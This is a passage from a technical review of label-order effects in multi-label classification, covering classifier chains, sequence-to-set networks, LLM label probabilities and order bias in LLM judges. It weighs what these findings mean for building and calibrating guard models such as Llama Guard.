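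The dynamic-programming method had the best average rank, 1.5 among seven methods on eight data sets, but the gains in F1 were often tiny. On two sets of European legal documents, order and even chaining itself made practically no difference. All the methods that finished within a week, including independent classifiers, scored between 0.859 and 0.861 on one set and between 0.717 and 0.719 on the other. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated tests on different parts of the data.

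The best order may also differ from one text to another. Trajdos and Kurzynski built a chain that can change its order for each new item without retraining. It uses naive Bayes, which treats each input as separate evidence and multiplies their contributions, so earlier labels can be added in any order. To choose the order, the software finds similar items with known labels, checks which labels an independent classifier predicts best on them, and puts those labels first. Read and colleagues report that a related approach, which trains several chains and chooses among them for each item, often gives better results than combining the predictions of all the chains by vote.

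The review by Read and colleagues concludes that searching for a good label order can improve results, but that no order is best in general. The best order depends on the measure of success, the base classifier, how the software searches for a set of labels, and the items being classified. Many orders give good results, so even a short search often finds one, but it usually doesn't reveal a pattern that would apply to another task. A long taxonomy has too many orders to try them all, with about 87 billion for 14 categories.

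Some researchers avoid choosing an order. In a model by Guo and Gu that the review describes, each classifier receives the answers for all the other labels. The software starts with provisional answers and updates them repeatedly, which may take hundreds or thousands of rounds for a single item.

### How a guard model differs from a chain

Like ordinary classifier chains, guard models that write lists are usually trained with the correct earlier labels and usually choose labels greedily in a single pass. They could therefore have the same problems, but they differ from chains in several ways, so the effects may not be the same size.

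A chain consists of separate small classifiers, which developers typically train from scratch on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A guard model instead makes every decision with one large network that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Read and colleagues note that strong base classifiers make many of a chain's links redundant, and a large guard model should similarly be able to recognise a home address without help from an earlier "S1". The "S1" may still affect its decision, because training also teaches the model to use earlier tokens wherever they help predict the next one.

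Each chain in these experiments was trained for its own order, so the comparisons combine the effect of different classifiers with the effect of different earlier answers. With a guard model, an experimenter can change the output order without changing the network, which isolates the effect of the earlier answers. But if the lists in the model's training data always followed the category numbering, the new order would differ from any it was trained on. Each chain was tested in the order it was trained for, so a guard model could be more sensitive to order than these experiments suggest.

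An ordinary chain passes on only a yes or a no, without indicating whether the earlier decision was close. A guard model's later steps can also use the internal computations that led to the earlier category, which may contain information about how uncertain that choice was. In this respect, a guard model is closer to the network of Touw and van de Velden.

Finally, a chain predicts every label, whereas a model like Llama Guard writes only the violated categories. For a message with two harms, the guard model needs to write only two of fourteen possible category codes, so errors have fewer steps over which to build up than in a chain of fourteen classifiers. But a guard model that ends its list too early omits every remaining category, whereas a chain that wrongly rejects Privacy still classifies the message for Self-Harm. The recurrent networks that Read and colleagues mention as relatives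 of chains can also stop too early, because they produce labels until they write an end marker.

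## Did neural networks that write label lists have the same problem?

Neural networks that write label lists had the same problem, and they resemble guard models more closely than classifier chains do. Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers trained single networks to write an item's labels one after another until they produced an end marker. Most were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each step to the next. They were far smaller than today's guard models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but developers could still use several of the remedies for order dependence.

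### Why a correct label could count as an error

Ordinary training compares the network's output with the training answer position by position. The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the token in the training answer. Suppose the training answer for the message about Sam Reed is "S7,S1", and the network gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "7" a probability of 0.35 as the first category. The loss at that position is −ln 0.35 = 1.05, and training pushes the probability of "1" down even though S1 is a correct category. If the training answer had been "S1,S7", the loss there would have been 0.51.

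*Sememe Prediction* (2018) points out that the loss treats a correct label in the wrong position just like a completely wrong label. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforced Sequence-to-Set Model for Multi-Label Text Classification*, call this problem "wrong penalty". Yazici, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Orderless Recurrent Models for Multi-label Classification*, give an extreme example from image labelling. Their network wrote "person, tie" for a photograph whose training answer was "tie, person", and the loss was 7.59. When the training answer was reordered to match, the loss was 0.04.

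If every training list follows the same order, the network can avoid the penalty, but Yazici and colleagues note that it then has to learn to sort the labels as well as predict them. If the lists come in random order, some penalty is unavoidable. Even a network that assigns full probability to the correct set of labels cannot predict which comes first, so its average loss per list cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two labels or ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for three.

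### Tests on shuffled and weakly related labels

Yang and colleagues tested their remedy on RCV1-V2, a collection of more than 800,000 news stories with 103 possible topics and about three per story. Their sequence-to-set model learns from a reward that ignores order. For each text, the network writes one list by random sampling and another by greedy decoding, and the reward for each list is its F1 against the correct set. If the sampled list scores higher than the greedy one, training makes it more probable. For example, if the correct set is S1 and S7, a sampled "S7,S1" or "S1,S7" would score 1 and a greedy "S1" would score 0.67, so training would favour the sampled list in either order.

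The full model has two parts that write labels. The first trains on sorted lists in the ordinary way and passes its internal states to the second, which learns from the reward. A simplified version has only the second part.

Yang and colleagues normally sorted the topics from most to least frequent. This order is informative because the topics form a tree, and broad topics are more frequent than the narrow ones beneath them. They then repeated the experiment with shuffled training lists. In a third test, they used only stories whose topics all came from a group with weak correlations, at most 0.28 between any two. The micro-F1 scores were:

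| Model | Sorted labels | Shuffled labels | Weakly correlated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent classifiers | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary list-writing network | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Sequence-to-set, simplified | 0.879 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| Sequence-to-set, full | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.866 |

Shuffling the labels removed almost all of the ordinary network's advantage over independent classifiers. Its score fell by only 0.009, which Yang and colleagues call a drastic decline. The simplified model's score also fell, by 0.006, even though that model learns from the reward alone and shuffling should not affect it. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain much of the ordinary network's decline too.

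Precision and recall give clearer evidence. Recall divided by precision is the number of labels a model wrote as a share of the correct number. When the labels were shuffled instead of sorted, this share fell from 95% to 89% for the ordinary network and from 99% to 87% for the full sequence-to-set model, but stayed at 95% for the simplified model. Only the models that learned from ordered lists wrote shorter lists after shuffling. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a model splits its probability between "A,B" and "B,A" and greedy decoding then stops after one label.

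*SGM* (2018) introduced the kind of list-writing network that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, and it reports a similar result on the same data. Shuffling the labels reduced that network's performance more than removing the mechanism that stops it from repeating a label did.

On weakly correlated labels, the ordinary network did no better than independent classifiers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for writing correct labels in a different order, but a simpler explanation is that knowing one such label does little to help predict the others. The sequence-to-set models still did slightly better, perhaps because they were trained on F1, the score also used to test them.

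### Training on the probability of a set

Qin and colleagues avoided the penalty by training on the total probability of all orderings of the correct set. The network can then put most of its probability on whichever ordering is easiest for it, which can differ between texts. A long list has too many orderings to add up all their probabilities, so they used beam search to find the 12 most probable orderings and summed only those.

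On a sample of RCV1, this raised macro-F1 from 0.561, for a network that learned lists sorted by frequency, to 0.607. Most of the gain came from the new training method. The new network scored 0.593 when it returned its most probable list, and choosing the most probable set instead added the remaining 0.014. However, training can take up to 12 times as long.

Qin and colleagues also tested an earlier objective by Vinyals and colleagues, which in effect multiplies the probabilities of the orderings instead of adding them. The product is high only if the network gives every ordering a high probability. This objective scored 0.578.

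### Letting the network choose the order

Reordering the labels in the training answer to match the network's output takes less computation. Yazici and colleagues keep each correctly predicted label in the position where the network wrote it, then assign the missed labels to the remaining positions to minimize the total loss.

On MS-COCO, a photograph collection with 80 object types, this method gave a per-class F1 of 64.3%, compared with 62.6% for lists sorted from frequent to rare. Independent classification scored 63.3%, so writing labels in a list helped only when the training order was flexible. The matching took less than a millisecond per image, while the rest of the training step took about 21 milliseconds. *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024) later used a similar idea for a transformer that writes occupation codes. The transformer's loss pairs each correct code with the best-matching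 code in the output, wherever that code appears.

In *Learning Context-Dependent Label Permutations for Multi-Label Classification* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2019), the network also learns an order for each input. It first samples a list. The software then removes the wrong labels, keeps the correct ones in the order written, adds the missed ones at the end in random order, and trains the network on the result. If a guard model wrote "S7,S3" for the message about Sam Reed, the new training answer would be "S7,S1". A second version also rewards each label according to how much it improves the score of the list so far.

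The results compare the strategies on two data sets. Delicious has 983 tags, with about 19 per item. EURLex has 3,993 labels for European legal documents, with about five per document. F1 per item is the average of the items' F1 scores.

| Order in training | F1 per item, Delicious | Macro-F1, Delicious | F1 per item, EURLex | Macro-F1, EURLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent labels first | 31.36 | 13.94 | 49.83 | 23.92 |
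| Rare labels first | 31.60 | 18.00 | 50.38 | 27.23 |
| One arbitrary fixed order | 32.74 | 16.48 | 50.39 | 24.95 |
| New random order each time | 32.45 | 13.00 | 49.34 | 22.17 |
| Network's own order | 34.43 | 17.33 | 51.04 | 26.25 |
| Network's own order plus reward | 35.80 | 18.00 | 53.61 | 29.96 |

The learned orders gave the best F1 per item on both data sets. On a third, Mediamill, which has 101 labels and about four per item, the best learned order beat the arbitrary fixed order by only 0.06 points. The benefit for a guard model with a short taxonomy could be just as small.

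A network that is always trained on the label order to which it currently assigns the highest probability can get stuck with a bad order. When Qin and colleagues tested this method on RCV1, it scored 0.539, worse than the frequency order, because training reinforced the network's early, largely random rankings. The same method scored 0.588 when the network was first trained on many random orders.

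### Drawing a random order

Simig and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model that writes each label as text, with a random label order for each training example. This prevents the network from learning a misleading association from a fixed sequence, as in the Tate Modern example, but the loss still penalizes a correct label that isn't next in the training answer. They also tried a loss that accepts any correct label not yet written. In the example with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, this loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05, whichever category comes first in the training answer.

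On EURLex, the new loss raised the first label's precision, measured with extra weight on rare labels, from 50.2% to 52.6%. It made practically no difference to precision over the first five labels. Simig and colleagues did not test a fixed order, so their results cannot show whether randomising the order helped.

Other experiments suggest that training on random orders has drawbacks. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, random order had the lowest macro-F1 on all three data sets. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so this is worrying for a guard model, because some serious harms are rare. Random order did make the first label more reliable on two of the data sets. On Delicious, the first label was correct 67% of the time, compared with 57% when frequent labels came first. The image network of Yazici and colleagues repeated a label in 58% of images after training on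 random orders, compared with 24% for frequent-first lists and 0.04% for their matching method. A modern transformer should repeat labels less, because it can attend directly to every label it has written.

Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, fixed the order of two labels only if they often occurred together and one predicted the other much better than the reverse. The more predictive label came first, and unrelated labels could appear in any order. Reversing the chosen orders lowered F1 by 12% on average, sometimes to slightly below the score for random orders.

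Madaan and colleagues also made the model write the number of labels before the list, as in "2,S1,S7". On three data sets, removing this number lowered F1 by 10% to 40%, while removing the chosen orders lowered it by 6% to 11%. Writing the number first commits the model to a list length before it might stop too early. However, they excluded texts with only one label, so the benefit could be much smaller for a guard model that rarely finds two harms.

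### Which strategy could a guard model use?

Label order still mattered when researchers fine-tuned larger language models. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide on four labels for online comments: toxic, obscene, insult and identity hate. They trained a separate version of each model for each of the 24 possible orders. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct label decisions was 84.2% in the default order, 82.6% in reverse and 85.8% in the best order. For Qwen2.5-3B, reversing the default order lowered the share from 76.2% to 71.0%. The best score out of 24 is partly luck, so comparing the default and reversed orders is a fairer guide to the effect of order.

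A developer who fine-tunes a guard model could choose among the same three strategies:

| Strategy | What the developer changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an order | Sort the categories in the training answers | The model can learn false associations from the sequence |
| Randomise the order | Shuffle the categories each time the model sees a text | Greedy decoding may stop early, and rare categories may suffer |
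| Let the model choose | Have the model write an answer, then reorder the training answer to match | Extra training time, and a risk that a poor early order persists |

Fixing or randomising the order changes only the training data, so both work with any ordinary fine-tuning software. (Randomising here means shuffling the labels in the answers, whereas Inan and colleagues shuffled the category codes.) If a developer fixes the order, putting rare harms first looks better than the popular frequent-first order. Rare-first lists raised macro-F1 by 3 to 4 points on all three of Nam and colleagues' data sets, and per-class F1 by 0.8 points for Yazici and colleagues. However, they make the first label less reliable. On Delicious, it was correct only 17% of the time.

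Nam and colleagues' reordering method is almost as easy to adopt, because it changes only the training answers and not the loss. It lengthened each pass through the training data by 6% to 63%. For a guard model, I would try this method first, starting from a model that has already learned the task so that its early preferences are not random.

Training on a reward that ignores label order requires reinforcement learning, which developers of harm monitors already use. *GSPR* (2025) describes a guard model that receives separate rewards for its verdict and its harm category. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) is closer to the sequence-to-set model. Its video monitor first learns the correct label sets by ordinary fine-tuning, then receives a reward for the overlap between its predicted set and the correct one. A reward for exact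 matches alone worked less well because it gives no credit for a partly correct set.

Training on set probability requires a custom loss, but it would take less computation for a guard model than for the networks of Qin and colleagues. A text with two or three harms has at most six orderings, so the software could add up the probabilities of all of them without a beam search.

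## How do large language models choose one label after another?

Developers build guard models on large language models, which were trained on far more text than the recurrent networks that learned to write label lists from scratch. This training might allow a model to take all the labels into account before it writes the first one. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside Llama 3 models and concluded that the models choose labels one at a time, as if each position in the list were a separate question with a single answer.

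### Reading the probabilities at each step

Ma and colleagues used models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each in three versions. They fine-tuned one version on the task itself. Of the other two, the base version has only learned to predict text, and Meta trained the instruct version to follow instructions. The base and instruct models received a prompt with the possible labels, ten worked examples and a new text. The models answered with a short JSON list, such as `{"label": ["surprise"]}`.

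Three of the four data sets involve judgement. SemEval contains tweets labelled with up to 11 emotions, GoEmotions contains online comments whose 27 emotions Ma and colleagues merged into seven, and MFRC contains Reddit posts labelled with six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. The fourth, Boxes, has objectively correct answers. Each example describes objects being moved between boxes, and the task is to identify what a given box now contains.

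Each time a model was about to write a label, Ma and colleagues recorded the probability of each label's first token and rescaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1. For a guard model, this would mean comparing the probabilities of "1", "7" and the other category numbers just after the letter S.

### One label takes nearly all the probability

The larger and fine-tuned models usually gave one label a probability close to 100%. On SemEval, the top label's probability was most often around 40% for the 8B base model, but it clustered near 100% for the 70B instruct and fine-tuned models. On Boxes, it was near 100% at every step. The second label's probability then rose to a similar level, even though it had often been close to zero one step earlier.

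For the message about Sam Reed, a model like this might give S1 a probability of 0.98 as the first label and S7 only 0.01, then give S7 0.97 once it has output S1. An operator who took the first probabilities as confidence scores would think the model had barely detected the address.

These spikes are not necessarily a fault, because the probability that the model writes a label next is not the probability that the label applies. The same is true of the sorted lists discussed earlier.

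Ma and colleagues also checked how often the next label the model wrote was the runner-up, the label with the second-highest probability. They counted only lists that continued. The runner-up came next in 30.8% to 51.9% of cases on SemEval, depending on the model, and in 50.2% to 77.8% on GoEmotions. A random choice among the ten other emotions on SemEval would be right 10% of the time, so their conclusion that the ranking of the labels doesn't predict what the model will do next is too strong. The ranking also predicted the next label better in larger models. In one comparison, the runner-up became the second label about 65% of the time for the 70B instruct model and about 50% for the 8B one.

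A runner-up that disappears can also be consistent with perfect probabilities. Suppose annotators would label a message either Threat and Privacy, with probability 0.6, or Violence and Privacy, with probability 0.4, and that the model always writes Privacy last. The probabilities for the first place are then:

| Category | Probability of being written first | Probability that it applies |
|---|---|---|
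| Threat | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Violence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 0 | 1 |

Greedy decoding writes Threat and then Privacy. Violence, the runner-up for the first label, never appears because it was an alternative to Threat rather than an additional label. Privacy is the only category certain to appear in the list, although its probability of being the first label is zero.

If the runner-up didn't come next, it usually didn't appear later either. It was missing from the rest of the list in 78% to 90% of such cases on SemEval and 91% to 99% on GoEmotions. This is partly because some lists have only two labels, so the runner-up can't appear if another label comes second.

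The difference between model versions is more worrying for guard models, because instruction training and fine-tuning both concentrated the probabilities further, and developers fine-tune guard models on this kind of list. None of the models tested was a guard model, but similar spikes in Llama Guard would be unsurprising.

### Why the lists come out short

Ma and colleagues found that, in most cases, the probabilities looked the same whether or not another label followed. On MFRC, the base models left more probability on a second label when they were about to continue the list than when they were about to stop. On SemEval, some models showed the opposite pattern, with a higher probability on the runner-up when the list was about to end.

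This result arises because Ma and colleagues compared only the labels with one another, but the choice to continue or stop comes at a later token, where the model writes either a comma or a closing bracket. In the eight-token Llama Guard answer, the corresponding choice is between the comma and the end marker at step 5. The probabilities there could show how close the model came to adding another category, even if those at step 4 do not.

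The worked examples had a clearer effect on list length. When Ma and colleagues changed the share of examples with several labels, the share of the model's answers with several labels changed roughly in step. Similarly, if most unsafe texts in a guard model's training data have only one category, perhaps because annotators had to choose as few as possible, the model might learn to usually list only one.

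Models from other families also tend to choose too few labels. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 multiple-choice questions, each with at least two correct answers. In 255 of the questions, the model had to check a text for eight kinds of toxicity. The prompt said that at least two answers were correct, but nearly all the models still chose too few on average. Llama 3.1 70B chose 1.12 too few per question and GPT-4.1 only 0.04 too few, while a few models chose slightly too many. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got the whole set right only 41.8% of the time, though newer models may well do better.

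Xu and colleagues then tried different prompts on three of the models. Telling the models how many answers were correct raised exact matches from 33.0% to 54.0%, although a guard model's operator wouldn't have that number. Asking for a separate decision on each option lowered exact matches to 30.5% and increased the average shortfall from 0.25 to 0.64 answers, so separate decisions don't guarantee a more complete answer.

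Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, show how much the output format can matter. They asked two models to classify 1,441 comments from users of a hospital software system, without any worked examples. The standard format asked for a main topic and then an optional second topic. In the alternative format, the model first listed all relevant topics and only then picked the main one. Choo and Hong also tried adding instructions on how to recognise a second topic. The table gives the share of comments for which the model reported only one topic:

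| Format | Magistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic first | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Main topic first, with instructions | 79.8% | 22.6% |
| Full list first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| Full list first, with instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

For both models, changing the format had a larger effect than adding the instructions. Choo and Hong suggest that once a model has written the main topic, "none" is an easy way to complete the answer. Their experiment cannot isolate this effect of order, because the question also differs between the two formats. Asking for an optional second topic makes it sound like an exception, while asking for all relevant topics encourages the model to list several.

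The longer lists were not always better. Human annotators found a single topic in 16.7% to 41.3% of a sample of 150 comments. Qwen3's figure was zero, so it must have added some false topics. With the full list first, Qwen3 assigned two topics to a comment containing only "XAI", the abbreviation for explainable AI. A guard model that made the same mistake would report an extra harm, which could send a message to the wrong team or block it for the wrong reason.

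### Does the model already know the second label?

A model might work out all the labels at the start and then write them down one by one. In that case, changing their order should do little harm. If it works out the second label only after writing the first, the first is more likely to influence the second.

Ma and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They took the activations from the last layer at the first label and trained one probe per label to predict which labels the model would write. They then scored the probes separately on the labels that came after the first. The scores are micro-F1:

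| Data set | 8B instruct, all labels | 8B instruct, later labels | 70B instruct, all labels | 70B instruct, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.903 | 0.217 | 0.856 | 0.440 |
| MFRC | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.819 | 0.550 |
| SemEval | 0.779 | 0.675 | 0.844 | 0.758 |

Ma and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models have not yet determined the later labels. This fits the results on GoEmotions and MFRC, but on SemEval the probes predicted later labels nearly as well as all labels. SemEval texts often have several labels, so the probes had more examples of later labels to learn from, and a shortage of such examples may partly explain the low scores on the other datasets. On GoEmotions, the probes for the 70B base model scored exactly zero on later labels, which looks more like a result of too little data than a property of the model.

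The last layer may also be a poor place to look, since it mainly serves to produce the next token. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined every layer while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B listed three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. From the middle layers onwards, the models raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including the first. In the late layers, they lowered the scores of answers they had already given. So, at least for factual lists, the later answers were already present inside the models when they wrote the first.

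Yan and Jia's findings may not hold for harm categories. They kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct, so they studied facts that the models knew well. The models also had to give exactly three answers, so they never had to decide whether a doubtful one belonged on the list.

Both studies found signs that the models use what they have already written. When Yan and Jia corrupted the earlier answers with noise and then restored the most important internal activations, the probability of the next answer recovered by about 0.55 or more. Ma and colleagues found that in the 8B base model on GoEmotions, each token in the labels already written received about 2.0% of the model's attention on average, compared with 0.24% for each input token. The input as a whole still received about 80% because it is much longer.

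A model must use its earlier labels to avoid repeating them, so this dependence can be harmless. It would be harmful if reporting S1 made the model more or less likely to report S7 for no good reason. Attention weights cannot distinguish the two cases, so an experimenter would have to compare the model's answers for the same text when different labels precede them.

Ma and colleagues also found that the first label in a list was on average more accurate than the second. Error propagation would produce this pattern, but so would a model that writes its most certain label first. The second label would then be harder to get right even if the first had no influence on it.

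### Other ways to score the labels

If the first set of probabilities doesn't measure confidence, an operator needs another source of scores. Ma and colleagues compared several on GoEmotions and MFRC, using the share of annotators who chose each label as the target. If two of three annotators chose "care", for example, the ideal score was 0.67. They tried four ways of getting scores from a model without further training:

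- comparing each label's score at the first step with the score for the answer "none";
- asking in a separate call whether each label is "reasonable" for the text;
- asking which of two labels fits better, for every pair of labels and "none", and combining the results into a ranking as in a sports league;
- letting the model write its list as usual and taking the highest probability that each label reaches at any step.

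For a 14-category taxonomy, asking a separate question about each label takes 14 calls, and the pairwise method takes 105. Taking the maximum probability over the steps needs no extra calls, but it requires access to the probabilities.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B instruct and three trained alternatives. BERT is a much smaller language model that reads the whole text and scores all the labels at once. The L1 distance is the total difference between a method's scores and the annotators' shares across all labels, so lower is better. F1 is calculated for each text and then averaged.

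| Method | L1, GoEmotions | F1, GoEmotions | L1, MFRC | F1, MFRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list, no scores | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Comparison with "none" | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Separate question per label | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Maximum over steps | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, written list | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
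| Fine-tuned Llama, maximum over steps | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Linear probes on Llama | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Asking about each label separately removes the influence of earlier labels, but it did not clearly improve the decisions. F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on GoEmotions and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on MFRC. Each test set had only 200 texts, so small differences are weak evidence. Separate questions did reduce the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, from 24.11 to 3.60 on GoEmotions and from 19.70 to 2.49 on MFRC. A plain list was bound to do badly on this measure, because Ma and colleagues scored each listed label as almost certain and each unlisted one as almost impossible.

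Taking the maximum over the steps did about as well as asking separate questions and took almost no extra computation. However, order still matters because the probabilities at each step depend on the labels already written. Suppose a guard model gives S1 a probability of 0.60 and S7 (Privacy) 0.35 at the first step, then writes S1. If it stops there, the score for S7 is 0.35. If it continues and gives S7 0.90 at the second step, the score is 0.90. A small change in the probability of writing a comma after S1 can therefore change the Privacy score greatly.

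Ma and colleagues treat BERT's strong results as further evidence that large language models choose labels one at a time. BERT's lead was smaller over the fine-tuned Llama, which is a fairer comparison because both models learned from the training data. The tables for the 8B and 70B models give the same figures for the fine-tuned Llama, so it is unclear which size those figures describe. The probes came close to BERT on MFRC using only activations from the first label, which suggests that Llama's internal state contained useful information that was missing from its written lists.

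Fine-tuning a model to give better answers can make its probability estimates worse. Ma and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B generally had a higher F1 than the base version, but a worse negative log-likelihood for the two methods that read label probabilities directly, because it was more confident when it was wrong.

A later comparison also favoured BERT. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on 5,000 news stories from RCV1, the collection with 103 topics. They took each label's confidence either from the probability of its first token when the model wrote it or from the model's own stated estimate. They then measured whether these scores were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the labels with a score of 70%, for example, are correct. Adding similar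 labelled stories to the prompt typically raised the large models' macro-F1 by around 20 points, but fine-tuned BERT models were still more accurate, better calibrated and up to 10,000 times faster. As before, the BERT models had the advantage of training on the task.

When both kinds of model learn the task, writing a list of labels can work better than making a separate yes/no decision for each one. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches on a set of conversations. As the taxonomy grew to 112 topics, macro-F1 fell by 35.5% for the separate decisions but by only 0.2% for the written lists. Most safety taxonomies are far shorter, so this difference may not matter for guard models.

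Other researchers accept that ordinary generation probabilities are poor confidence scores and are trying to replace them. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) addresses the problem for Llama Guard. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence–Guided Online Adaptation for LLM-based Multi-Label Classification*, compare a label only with the labels that could validly have taken its place at the same step. *Koa-decision* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues' findings, avoids generating labels in sequence by training a model to spread its probability over all applicable labels at a single token.

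## Does an earlier judgement pull the later ones?

Most tests of whether one decision affects the next have used language-model judges, which score the quality of a text. A judge that scores a summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one answer is the tested system most like a guard model that checks a message for several harms, because the judge gives each new score with the earlier ones in its context.

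### A correlation of 0.979

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to score news summaries on those four criteria, in that order and in a single answer. Coherence describes how well the sentences fit together, and consistency whether the summary matches the article's facts, so a summary can have one without the other. Yet GPT-4's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.979 (1 would be a perfect straight line), compared with 0.315 for human experts. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the human habit of staying close to a number just seen.

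The correlation alone does not show that the first score influenced the second. GPT-4 might have based both scores on one overall judgement of each summary, in which case they would match just as closely if it gave them in separate calls. The human correlation is also low partly because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

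In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to the first, second, third or fourth place in GPT-3.5's answer. This changed the output order, and presumably the order in the instructions too. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of summaries that the model and the experts rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. It was 0.400 with coherence first, 0.391 with it second, 0.359 with it third and 0.368 with it fourth. Ignoring ties, GPT-3.5 ranked 70.0% of pairs as the experts did when coherence came first and 68.4% when it came last. A shared impression would not produce this decline, but the decline is small and uneven enough that it might be due to chance. Both models are now several generations old.

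### Rotating the criteria

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on six open-weight models. The models scored 400 news summaries on four criteria and 96 stories on six criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions listed the criteria, told the model to evaluate them in that order, and asked for one line per criterion with no explanation. Reordering the list therefore changed the order of the criteria in both the prompt and the output.

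To separate the effect of a position from the effect of the criterion that happens to occupy it, Xu and colleagues used what they call balanced permutation. They start with one order, repeatedly move the first criterion to the end, and then do the same with the reversed list. For the summaries, this gives eight orders:

| Forward | Reversed |
|---|---|
| coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | relevance, fluency, consistency, coherence |
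| consistency, fluency, relevance, coherence | fluency, consistency, coherence, relevance |
| fluency, relevance, coherence, consistency | consistency, coherence, relevance, fluency |
| relevance, coherence, consistency, fluency | coherence, relevance, fluency, consistency |

Each criterion occupies each position exactly twice. If position had no effect, a summary's coherence score would be about the same in all eight orders. For each model and criterion, Xu and colleagues ranked the positions by score within each text, then used a Friedman test to check whether some positions ranked consistently higher across texts. The effect of position was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests, and both exceptions were on the stories.

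The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and the type of text, which is large enough to matter. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. On the stories, the same model scored engagement 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. The models showed no common pattern, so no position is safe for all of them.

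These results establish order dependence more firmly than the earlier ones, but the design measures the effect of a criterion's place in the list and doesn't show that a particular earlier score influenced a later one. A criterion could score differently in fourth place because three scores come before it, or because its description is further down the prompt. Rotation also keeps most neighbouring criteria together. In the eight orders above, consistency comes first twice, directly after coherence three times and directly after fluency three times, but never directly after relevance.

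### Does averaging over orders help?

Xu and colleagues also compared scores averaged over all the rotated orders with scores averaged over the same number of calls in one fixed order. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst positions, and how much rotation raised the correlation with human ratings. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Model | Gap, stories | Gain, stories | Gap, summaries | Gain, summaries |
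|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.090* | 0.23 | 0.034* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.021* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.019 | 0.53 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.043* | 0.21 | 0.031* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.43 | 0.023* |

Qwen3.5-9B, the model with the largest gaps, had no significant gain in correlation with human ratings. This can happen because correlation ignores any shift that applies equally to all texts. If putting engagement first adds half a point to every story's engagement score, the ranking and the correlation stay the same, but some stories may cross a cut-off. Guard models use cut-offs to make decisions, so a small gain in correlation is no evidence that order is harmless for them.

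### The order of the score options

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues left the criteria alone and changed the order of the possible scores. The model judged one criterion at a time, using a prompt that described what each score from 1 to 5 means. Xu and colleagues tested ten rotated orders of those descriptions. The model wrote a single score at the end, so only the prompt order changed.

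Without any bias, each position would receive 20% of the choices. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B favoured the last option, choosing it 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. An instruction to ignore the order barely changed the bias, but adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced it by about a third.

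The bias also appeared with only two options, as in a yes/no question. Gemma-3-27B's average lean on the two-point scale corresponds to choosing the favoured position about 59% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B's to about 52%. The equivalent in a guard model is the order in which the instructions mention "safe" and "unsafe".

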